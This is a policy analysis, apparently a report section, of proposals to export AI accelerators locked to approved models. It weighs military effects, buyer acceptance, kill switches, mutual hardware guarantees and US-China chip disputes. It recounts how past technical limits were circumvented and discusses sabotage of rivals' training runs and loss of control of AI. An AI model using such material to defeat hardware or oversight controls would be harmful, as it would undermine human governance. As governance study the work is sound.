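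The comparison with 100,000 chips is misleading for an army that downloads a finished model. At the earlier estimate of 50 agents for every four H100s, the 16 H100s that the military laboratory requested could run 200 agents. Hacking can also take little computing. Each Firefox attack by GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000. If all of that went on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would pay for 400 hours on one chip, or about a day on 16.

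Rizzo's point about domestic chips is stronger. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that China had chips of its own equivalent to about 900,000 H100s in the spring. The largest contract WireScreen documents is for a cluster of 474 servers, which would hold 3,792 chips if each server had eight. Chinese factories could supply that many. Cheung and Lau also found that one of the largest DeepSeek-related military contracts went to a company whose equipment relies mainly on Huawei processors. The PLA's continued requests for Nvidia chips suggest that it finds them better or easier to use, but don't suggest that it couldn't manage without them.

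The Chinese government has said little. An embassy spokesperson told The New York Times that China favours cooperation and opposes turning technology and economic issues into weapons. The defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about the military's use of AI, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

### How civilian and military computing overlap

The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any, by running DeepSeek's Nvidia-trained models on Huawei hardware. In a January letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said Nvidia had enabled DeepSeek to reach leading performance on chips now under export controls. China's policy of *military-civil fusion* encourages such transfers from civilian companies to the military, and private companies won most of the DeepSeek-related military contracts that Cheung and Lau identified.

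Rented computing and university purchases make civilian and military use even harder to separate. C4ADS lists an order for networking equipment for a medical AI platform at Peking University, which has indirect ties to the defence industry. The order may be purely medical, but an exporter could not easily verify that, and another department could later use the equipment.

This overlap makes the ban on training more important than the ban on agents. If a country's civilian developers could buy only sealed chips, its army would have fewer new domestic models to adopt. The army could still use existing models and any that foreign developers publish. Bresnick describes export controls as a way to buy time for the US armed forces, and a restriction on training would do much the same.

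### What non-agentic accelerators would change

The effect on each military capability depends on which version of the chip is exported. A strict version would run only narrow approved models. A looser version would also run an approved chatbot, which a buyer could turn into a planning agent. The looser chip might still hinder cyber operations, because the exporter could choose a chatbot trained to refuse hacking requests, and the owner could not retrain it. Neither version would run the password cracker hashcat or a weapons simulation, because these are not AI models.

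The table assumes that the lock works and that the restriction covers only data-centre accelerators. It also assumes that the army keeps its existing chips and can obtain some others, as China's can, which is why no entry is "stopped". An army with no other source of large accelerators would lose much more of the capability in the lower rows, but its drones would be unaffected.

| Capability | Hardware it needs | Strict chip | Chip that also runs a chatbot |
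|---|---|---|---|
| Homing on a target the operator chose | One edge chip | Untouched | Untouched |
| Drone that chooses its own target | One edge chip | Untouched | Untouched |
| Training a target recogniser | One gaming card for a day or two | Untouched | Untouched |
| Training drone swarms in large simulations | Probably many accelerators | Slowed | Slowed |
| Sensor fusion and target suggestions | Edge chips or a few servers | Slowed slightly | Slowed slightly |
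| Planning and intelligence agents | One or more servers | Slowed | Untouched |
| Cyber agents | One or more servers | Slowed | Slowed slightly |
| Password cracking and weapons simulation | Servers or a supercomputer | Slowed | Slowed |
| Training new large language models | Thousands of accelerators | Slowed most | Slowed most |

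## Would foreign states buy limited chips, and would the limits last?

Foreign states have bought deliberately weakened technology when it gave them most of what they wanted and nobody sold an equal substitute. Some of those limits lasted for decades, but many buyers began building a replacement once they saw that the seller could cut them off. China has rationed its purchases of American chips that are far less restricted than non-agentic accelerators, so it would probably buy few of the accelerators. Friendly states have fewer alternatives, but they want to train their own models, which a sealed chip would prevent.

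### Export-grade encryption

In the early 1990s, US law classified strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper without the key may have to try every possible one. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to exports with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered an American version with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys.

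A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 a French researcher found the key to a test message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as much work as trying every 40-bit key, which is far beyond any computer.

Foreign customers accepted the weak version largely because they wanted the browser and did not know the encryption was weaker. In 1997 Swedish journalists reported that members of parliament and tax officials were using the export version of Lotus Notes, an American email program. The program used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key to the message in a form that only the US National Security Agency could read. The agency had to search only the remaining 40 bits, about one 17-millionth of the work anyone else faced. Lotus had announced this a year earlier, but many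 of its Swedish customers apparently did not know.

The limit lasted about eight years. A free program written in Australia restored full-strength encryption to the international Netscape browser, and a 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The limit was costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who looked for it. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a review.

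The weak keys remained a security risk long afterwards because web servers kept supporting them for old browsers. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make a modern browser and server use export-grade keys. More than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted them, including some that served US government sites. Chipmakers could repeat this mistake because making one design is cheaper than making two. A shut-off circuit meant for exported accelerators could easily end up, along with any flaws it had, in chips used by American hospitals and power companies.

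### The degraded GPS signal

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS). From 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. American forces had receivers that could remove the errors. Other countries accepted the poorer signal because it was free and still very useful. The only similar system, Russia's GLONASS, fell into disrepair in the late 1990s.

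Engineers soon found a simple way around the errors. A receiver at a precisely surveyed point can compare its true distance from a satellite with the distance calculated from the signal. If the calculated distance is 60 metres too long, a nearby ship's receiver will have almost the same error, so the ship can subtract 60 metres. The US Coast Guard itself broadcast such corrections to ships, reducing errors to less than 10 metres. During the Gulf War, the US military switched off the degradation because it had too few military receivers and many soldiers were using civilian ones.

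President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000. By then the United States expected to be able to deny GPS in a war zone without degrading it everywhere. Even with better accuracy, other states had reason to want their own systems, because the United States could still withhold the signal in a crisis. The European Union funded Galileo in 2002 and began service in 2016, China completed its global BeiDou system in 2020, and India built a regional one.

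### Reactors and their fuel

The earlier comparison between limited chips and reactor fuel depends on civilian uranium being hard to turn into bomb material. Most nuclear power stations use *light-water reactors*, which are cooled by ordinary water. Operators have to shut these reactors down to refuel them, so fuel is hard to remove secretly. The used fuel contains some plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, so international inspectors count the fuel and monitor it with cameras and seals.

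Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further in a 2009 agreement with the United States, giving up uranium enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. It then bought four South Korean reactors, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity. The selling countries use similar reactors themselves, so the UAE gave up very little civilian benefit.

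The main nuclear sellers also agreed to impose similar conditions, so a buyer who disliked one seller's conditions would find much the same ones elsewhere. They did this through a group they formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors monitored it. Chip sellers would find a similar agreement harder to arrange, since China is both a target of the limits and a possible seller.

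Doubts about supply weakened the arrangement. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new orders for enriched fuel because its plants were fully booked. Brazil, whose orders had become uncertain, agreed the next year to buy enrichment technology from West Germany, and European countries expanded their own enrichment industry. Under a 1978 law that required customers to allow inspection of all their nuclear sites, the United States later stopped fuelling two reactors it had supplied to India at Tarapur. France took over the fuel supply in 1982.

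North Korea, which ank used as the test case for exported chips, once accepted a similar trade. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production under inspection in return for a promise of two light-water reactors and, until they were ready, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. Nobody finished the reactors, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The plutonium freeze had held for eight years, but it did not cover uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. An army that bought sealed chips could likewise run its agents on other hardware.

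### Graphics cards that slowed mining

Nvidia has already sold chips designed to detect and slow one kind of work. In 2021 people were buying so many of its graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers could not find cards at normal prices. Mining meant repeating a calculation called a hash to earn coins. Nvidia introduced a limiter on a new card in February, and from May it sold more models labelled *Lite Hash Rate*. When a card detected Ethereum mining, it cut the mining speed by about half.

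Gamers had reason to welcome the limit, which did not slow games and might leave more cards in the shops, but miners had a strong incentive to defeat it. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from the first card. Independent developers had recovered about 70% of full mining speed on the newer cards by August 2021, and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later, so the limit no longer mattered.

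Detecting agents would be much harder than detecting mining. Ethereum miners all ran the same published calculation, which read from a large table in memory in a distinctive way, whereas an agent and a chatbot can send identical work to the chip. The developers who defeated the mining limit were also small teams without a state's laboratories or budget. An allow-list would not need to recognise work by its pattern, but a mistake in Nvidia's own software could still let unapproved work run.

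### How China received the H20 and H200

Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, so reduced computing power did not deter them. The Chinese government's objections became much stronger in July 2025, soon after the United States reopened sales. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The regulator also asked Nvidia for evidence, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

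In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, Fortune (2025) reported. There is no public evidence of a hidden switch in the H20, but Nvidia cannot easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors lacks one.

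The lawmakers' tracking requirement was only a proposal at the time. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the regulator will be able to cite a law, even if American officials rely on audits.

China's government may also have raised the security complaint to help Huawei. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* describes both the public security warnings and energy-efficiency rules that discouraged the use of some American chips. It notes that Anthropic and Google moved much of their work away from Nvidia chips without political pressure, so Chinese developers could probably do so too, though not quickly. American officials had defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent, which gave China's government another reason to refuse.

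China's treatment of the H200 suggests that protecting domestic chipmakers mattered at least as much as security. In December 2025, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) described large Chinese companies pressing their government for access to the chip. Meanwhile, China's security ministry was reportedly considering making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs.

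In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials had worried about cybersecurity and domestic chipmakers, but demand for computing power had soared. If officials were convinced that the chips contained kill switches, it would have been odd to let the country's leading AI companies use them, though a small quota would limit the danger.

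Deliveries were even smaller. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the United States had cleared them to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The Chinese government wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, and regulators said the companies could ship chips to Hong Kong. Shipping there fit both governments' rules, because Hong Kong has its own customs system and US export law treats it as part of China.

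Nvidia then stopped the sales itself. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would no longer ship licensed chips of this generation to China, as Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, twice Grunewald's estimate of deliveries. Chips that stayed in Hong Kong might explain some of the difference.

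China's reason for relaxing its limits counts against the non-agentic proposal. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it continued to pursue self-sufficiency. A sealed chip cannot train models, so it would not ease that bottleneck. Chinese buyers also continue to seek chips without such limits. A Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around export-restricted Nvidia processors.

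China can also retaliate. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and military equipment, and in December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States in response to chip controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of that ban in November 2026, despite the new US rule on renting chips. If the United States offered China limited chips or nothing, China might well bring the ban back.

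### Kill switches and limits that buyers can check

Nvidia answered the Chinese regulator's accusations in August 2025 with a blog post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in shut-off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable many machines at once. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and few people bought it.

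The hacking argument is a good one against ank's design, in which every chip depends on a server that can shut it down. It is weaker against a fixed limit that needs no outside signal, such as a cap on the speed of links between chips. In the post, Nvidia also approves of software features that users control and rejects permanent restrictions, but its own mining cards had a restriction that customers could not turn off, though Nvidia told buyers about it and printed it on the label.

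O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for limits that everyone can verify in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. If governments could reliably check a few agreed facts about exported chips, such as their location, they might have less need to ban sales, and chipmakers could sell to more customers. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls.

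Buyers have a different problem, as Vipra points out in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. Even if the United States published the agreed limits, other countries could not verify that it had added no secret ones, or that it was not making unrestricted chips for itself. Vipra also expects governments to use such controls for purposes beyond the original one, and argues that states need to trust each other before they can agree on the technology. The Clipper Chip supports this objection, because customers did not want a device that gave the government access to the keys, even though the government was open about it.

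Publishing the design would make it riskier for the seller to hide a control in the chip, especially if the buyer could choose chips at random and have its own laboratory take them apart. The buyer still could not rule out a hidden control. Letting several governments approve any shut-off would also help reassure the buyer, but the exporter would lose some of the control that made the limited chip attractive.

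### What friendly states want

The proposal applies to "foreign countries", which would include America's allies. Most of these allies want *sovereign AI*, meaning AI they can run, and often train, under their own laws and on their own territory. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so that Europeans could train large models at home. These sites would have little purpose if the chips could run only what was on an American list of approved models.

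The United States also needs Europe's cooperation, since ASML is a Dutch company. Phillips-Robins warned that selling H200s to China would make it harder to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to limit their own exports. Offering those countries only sealed chips would probably anger them more.

The Gulf states have accepted many conditions to get unrestricted chips. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Chinese equipment from its data centres before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump announced partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that were to bring them millions of advanced chips. According to Phillips-Robins, the first approvals came six months later and covered only 35,000 chips, reportedly in part because Lutnick wanted the Emirates to make promised investments first.

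The Gulf governments tolerated this because they wanted to host large data centres, sell computing power to others and develop their own models, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon. The restrictions they agreed to applied to their partners and customers, so the chips could still do all of this. With sealed chips, they would get much less in return for cooperating.

India has already bought a limited American computer. In the 1980s it wanted a Cray supercomputer for a research institute, but the US government feared that Indian scientists would use it for weapons research, so it offered a smaller Cray for weather forecasting, with safeguards against other uses. India accepted because better monsoon forecasts were valuable and it had no comparable machine. But in 1988 it set up a centre to build its own supercomputers, and the centre finished its first in 1991. More recently, the Indian government has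 subsidised tens of thousands of accelerators, partly so that local companies can train models in Indian languages.

For now these countries have few other places to buy. AMD and Google are also American, so the same rule could cover their chips. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI processors anywhere could violate US export rules. Vipra points to RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that processors follow, which India, China and the European Union support. It would free a chip designer from licensing someone else's instruction set. But the designer would still need an advanced factory, fast memory and software that developers want to use, and acquiring all of those would take many years.

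The US government could exempt its allies from the limits and sell limited chips only to rivals. That would avoid most of the dispute with allies, but the remaining customers would have the most reason to suspect a hidden switch. Some countries that are neither allies nor rivals might otherwise receive few or no American chips, and they could still find limited ones useful for hospital software or translation.

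### When buyers accept a limit

Reactors are the most successful of these cases, and the table compares them with a sealed chip of the kind ank described.

| What helped buyers accept | Light-water reactor | Sealed chip sold to China | Sealed chip sold to a friendly state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian benefit | Full supply of electricity | Approved models only, no training | Approved models only, no training |
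| Lack of a better substitute | Most sellers set similar conditions | Huawei, smuggled and rented chips | Few substitutes for several years |
| Limits the buyer can check | Published rules and international inspectors | No way to rule out a hidden control | The same, but with more trust in the seller |
| Time before a cutoff takes effect | A year or more per load of fuel, and longer with a stockpile | A few days | A few days |

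An exporter could improve the result in the last row by issuing a licence that lasted for years, as a stock of fuel does, instead of requiring frequent contact with the server. But if an army misused the chips, the exporter would then have to wait years to stop it. The exporter could improve the result in the first row by letting buyers train their own models, but buyers could then train one to run as an agent.

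Even a chip that met all these conditions might not stay limited for long. Developers took 15 months to defeat Nvidia's mining limit completely. If the lock on an exported chip held, buyers would have to develop substitutes. Europe's substitute for GPS took 14 years to go from funding to first service. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain only three to four years behind Nvidia's, so China could replace limited chips much sooner if Huawei can get enough memory to mass-produce its own chips.

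## How would selling only limited chips change the military balance?

Selling a rival only limited chips would leave its military AI weaker than if it could buy general-purpose chips in large numbers, but stronger than if it could buy no chips at all. Limited chips would still help its army because civilians could move their work onto them and free other chips for agents. The rival could respond by withholding minerals that the seller's missiles need, and it might see the policy as an attempt to keep it permanently weaker, since the seller would keep its own agents.

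### How a limited chip frees a general-purpose one

Suppose a rival has 100 units of general-purpose computing. Civilians need 60 of them for work that involves no agents, such as translation and medical imaging, which leaves 40 for agents. The rival then imports L units of limited chips. Civilians move as much work as they can onto the new chips, so the computing left for agents is:

100 − max(0, 60 − L)

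The second term is the civilian work that still needs general-purpose chips. If the rival imports 60 limited units, this term falls to zero, leaving all 100 of its general-purpose units for agents. If it imported 60 general-purpose units instead, it would have 160, and civilian work would use 60 of them, again leaving 100 for agents.

| Units imported | Left for agents if the imports are limited | Left for agents if the imports are general-purpose |
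|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 130 |
| 150 | 100 | 190 |

The limit makes no difference until imports exceed what civilians need, but it makes a large difference when imports reach 150 units. However, if an exporter that had been selling nothing began selling 60 limited units, the computing available for agents would rise from 40 to 100.

The calculation assumes that limited chips can do all the civilian work, that civilian demand stays at 60, and that the limit holds. Changing these assumptions changes the result:

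- **Substitution.** A strict chip that runs only narrow models might handle a quarter of the civilian work, or 15 units. Agents could then never get more than 55 units, however many strict chips the rival bought. The strict chip frees less computing for the army for the same reason that civilians find it less useful.
- **Demand.** If civilian demand grew to 120 units, the limit would have no effect until imports passed 120. If civilians switched to agents for work such as programming, the limit would take effect sooner, but it would also deny them something they wanted.
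- **The lock.** If the rival unlocked a tenth of 150 limited units, agents would get 115 instead of 100. If the approved list included a chatbot that could drive agents, the figure for planning agents would be close to 190. With 60 imported units or fewer, a broken lock would change nothing, because civilians would be using the equivalent of all those chips anyway.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that the best AI chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. If the rival had imported all 100 of its units and the exporter replaced them with limited chips as they aged, the rival's agents would eventually get no units instead of 40. A country that made half its own chips would end up with 50 general-purpose and 50 limited units, and its agents would still get 40. The policy would therefore work best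 against countries that depend entirely on the exporter, and many of those are the exporter's friends.

The Chinese army could probably meet its need for planning agents with the first few units in any row of the table. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, the AI chips inside China are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. If that is 100 units, one unit is 18,000 H100s, which could run about 225,000 agents at the earlier rate of 50 agents for every four chips. The remaining units would matter more for training new models, running very large simulations and strengthening the civilian economy that pays for the army.

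### What the seller could gain

The main benefit would be a longer lead. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing and equally good methods would reach each level of ability about two years later at the slowest rate, or about seven months later at the fastest. The best Chinese models lag by less than that on most tests, perhaps because their developers also learn from the leader's outputs.

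A lead of some months helps only if an army can use it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used more systematically in the Second. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubts that the lead has been worth much so far. He argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that there is no evidence of any army using an advanced generative model that would be decisive in a future war. An army would probably keep such a model secret, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. But the controls already have costs, and Triolo is right that nobody properly estimated the benefits to weigh against them.

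Limited chips might also reduce the number of capable attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to deter one another, but consider terrorists and small pariah states too unpredictable to deter. To restrict what these groups can obtain, they propose chips that stop working outside an approved country or need permission to switch from inference to training. They expect these features to be imperfect but to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

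Limited chips would restrain terrorist groups better than a large state, because a terrorist group is unlikely to have a laboratory that can open a sealed processor. But hacking needs so little computing power that the policy would probably reduce the scale of attacks more than the number of attackers.

The seller might gain leverage as well. It could sell a country limited chips first, then offer general-purpose ones in return for inspections or an arms agreement. This would work only if the buyer badly wanted the better chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies wanted more H200s, but the Chinese government, which would negotiate any deal, limited how many they could buy.

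Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms and smuggling have reduced the seller's leverage, and that American policy has changed too often for allies to plan around it. The British think tank proposes that allies coordinate chip controls together with limits on training and on who can use advanced models.

A long lead could make an agreement less likely, because the leader would have more to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic arms in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

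### Minerals, magnets and drone parts

Chip restrictions can encourage a rival to make its own chips, but the evidence that they have done so in China is mixed. Triolo considers the effect large and adds that the United States now knows less about what Chinese chip factories can do, because the rules forced American companies to withdraw staff from them. If China bought fewer American chips because they were limited, American companies would also lose contact with Chinese data centres.

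China has also shown that it can restrict exports in return. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. It expanded the system that October, then suspended the expansion. Triolo attributes these measures to American technology controls. But the April measure came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, so chip controls were probably not the only cause.

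All American missile guidance systems contain the magnets, according to Triolo, and new sources of supply are still years away. He thinks China is unlikely ever to license them for American military use. China would then be selling an input to civilians while withholding it from the armed forces, which is similar to ank's proposal. The substitution effect would apply here too. If American carmakers could import Chinese magnets, they would need fewer from other countries, and missile makers could buy those instead.

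Drones are another weak point for the seller. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that many states rely on Chinese manufacturers for important drone and robot parts. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China tightened its export controls on drones and their key components in response to restrictions by the US telecommunications regulator. China could do the same over chips. Limits on data-centre chips would barely affect China's drones, so a dispute over chips could slow America's autonomous weapons more than China's.

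### China's response to the November 2026 rule

China objected to the latest US control, the remote-access rule, the day after it became public. On 17 November, a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning an attempt to apply American law in other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far.

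China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, asked for talks and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The rule took effect two days later, on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two were friendly in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China also kept its gallium ban suspended, so it did not use one of its strongest forms of leverage.

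This restraint might not last. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a trade truce between the two countries is due to end in January, which gives China a reason to wait and bargain. China's reaction to limited chips would probably depend on what they replaced. It would lose nothing if the United States offered them in addition to the H200s it already licenses. But if they replaced the H200s, China would have a new restriction to retaliate against that openly named its army as the target.

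### Taiwan

Chip policy could also affect the risk of war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues write that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade at 10% or more. An invasion would probably stop TSMC's production. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and might give China the lead, because China has spent heavily on its own factories.

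Export restrictions make that imbalance worse. Suppose Taiwan makes 100 units of AI chips a year. If China receives 30 of them, a war that stops production would make China lose 30 units a year and everyone else 70. If China receives none, everyone else would lose all 100. Selling China limited chips would give it more reason to keep the factories running than selling it nothing, but less than selling it general-purpose chips. If the supply of limited chips stopped, China would lose computing that its hospitals and companies used, and would have to move their work back onto general-purpose chips, leaving fewer of those for agents.

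This argument should carry little weight in choosing a chip policy. A decision to invade would depend mainly on China's political aims, its chance of winning and the risk of war with the United States. China also buys many other chips from Taiwan, including ones for phones and cars, and it would lose those in an invasion whatever happened to its supply of AI chips. Building factories elsewhere, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, is the more reliable remedy, although it is expensive and slow.

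Restricting chip sales in peacetime could also weaken deterrence. Severe trade restrictions are among the main penalties for aggression, so a country that already faces some of them has less to lose by starting a war. Chips are only a small part of China's trade, so the effect is probably small, but it would grow if the United States restricted other civilian technology in the same way.

### The security dilemma

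Two states may each arm only to protect themselves, but because neither can be sure of the other's intentions, each sees the other's preparations as a threat and arms further. Both end up poorer and less safe. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is most dangerous when defensive weapons are hard to distinguish from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

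AI agents appear to meet both conditions, at least in cyber operations. An agent that searches its own country's networks for flaws can search an enemy's too. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage against power grids and other critical infrastructure.

If the United States sold only limited chips abroad and kept general-purpose chips for its own armed forces, Chinese military planners would have to prepare for an enemy with AI agents that it was trying to deny to China. They could not assume that the United States would use those agents only for defence, even though American officials might regard the limited chips as purely defensive because those chips cannot run agents.

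Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. They predict a standoff they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which each side sabotages any project that might give the other permanent dominance. A state might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres and finally bomb the centres themselves. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so fear of a rival's progress does not always lead to war.

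Their prediction is about attempts to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. An agent that plans fuel deliveries would be very unlikely to provoke an air strike. The ban on training is more likely to cause alarm. Onni Aarne and James Petrie, who also worked on the flexHEG design, explain why in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody could close it. A state that was falling behind but still had a strong army might be tempted to attack while it still could.

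So far China has responded to chip controls with smuggling, domestic investment and trade measures, all far less severe than attacking a data centre. Its leaders may not believe that China's lag in AI will become permanent, since Chinese models remain only months behind. A stronger restriction might change their minds. Selling only limited chips could be the most dangerous policy, because it might frighten China without disarming it. China would keep enough general-purpose computing to run many agents.

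### One-sided and mutual limits

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rivals would keep an agreement to limit AI. A version of this model shows how one-sided limits differ from such an agreement. It assigns each side a value of 1 for the present balance of power, 1.5 for winning an AI race, and 0 for losing the race or for a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control of the AI.

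Suppose a side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning, provided that the race does not end in catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Breaking the agreement is then worth:

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost the same as the value of keeping the agreement. Keeping it is better if the chance of catastrophe is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie conclude from similar assumptions that even a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough for both sides to keep an agreement. If a catastrophe is worse than losing, a smaller chance would be enough.

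Accepting a one-sided limit would leave the rival in a weaker position, worth perhaps 0.6. It would race instead if it thought it had an even chance of winning, because racing would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675. If the restriction cut its chance of winning to 30%, racing would be worth only 0.405, and it would accept the weaker position. One-sided limits can therefore be stable when they leave the rival with little chance of winning. China has its own chipmakers, and its AI models are close to the best American ones, so it has reasons to think it could win. The calculation also leaves out sabotage, which might appeal to a state that could not win by racing.

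Mutual limits could take several forms. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise:

- A *balance of power guarantee* keeps any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computation used in training, share access to the best models, or give each bloc the power to withhold operating licences from the other's chips.
- A *sovereignty guarantee* lets the leader continue, but the leader has to show that it is not developing ways to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, or deploying powerful new offensive weapons.

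Leading states would prefer the second promise and lagging states the first. A lagging state also has reason to bargain early, while it still has other kinds of power. Under the proposal to sell only non-agentic accelerators abroad, a rival would receive neither promise. The seller could add a sovereignty guarantee, but proving that no new weapon threatened a rival's deterrent might require monitoring the seller's whole research system.

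Mutual limits would also make the hardware easier to trust. In one design that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor and the chip runs only if both processors agree, so neither side could hide a way around the rules in its own processor. They suggest a second set of protections might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. A similar arrangement could reduce China's fear of secret controls in American chips, but the United States would have to accept Chinese components in its own data centres.

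The proposal is hardest to apply to military systems. Aarne and Petrie consider putting such processors in drones, so that states could prove to each other that a human must approve an attack. They call the idea speculative because a state might replace the processor when war began. It would also be hard to make a chip that could detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. Barnett expects some states to refuse to let inspectors count the chips in secret military data centres.

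Barnett proposes moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and banning the largest training runs, with each state checking the others. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, chips might also have to prove that they were running only approved models. This requirement is close to ank's allow-list, but it would bind every participating country. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires mutual verification.

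The United States and China have taken a first step toward mutual limits. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. According to Bessent in the AsiaOne report, they agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent did not explain how either side would verify this. The word "major" could also still allow a drone to choose a tank as a target by itself.

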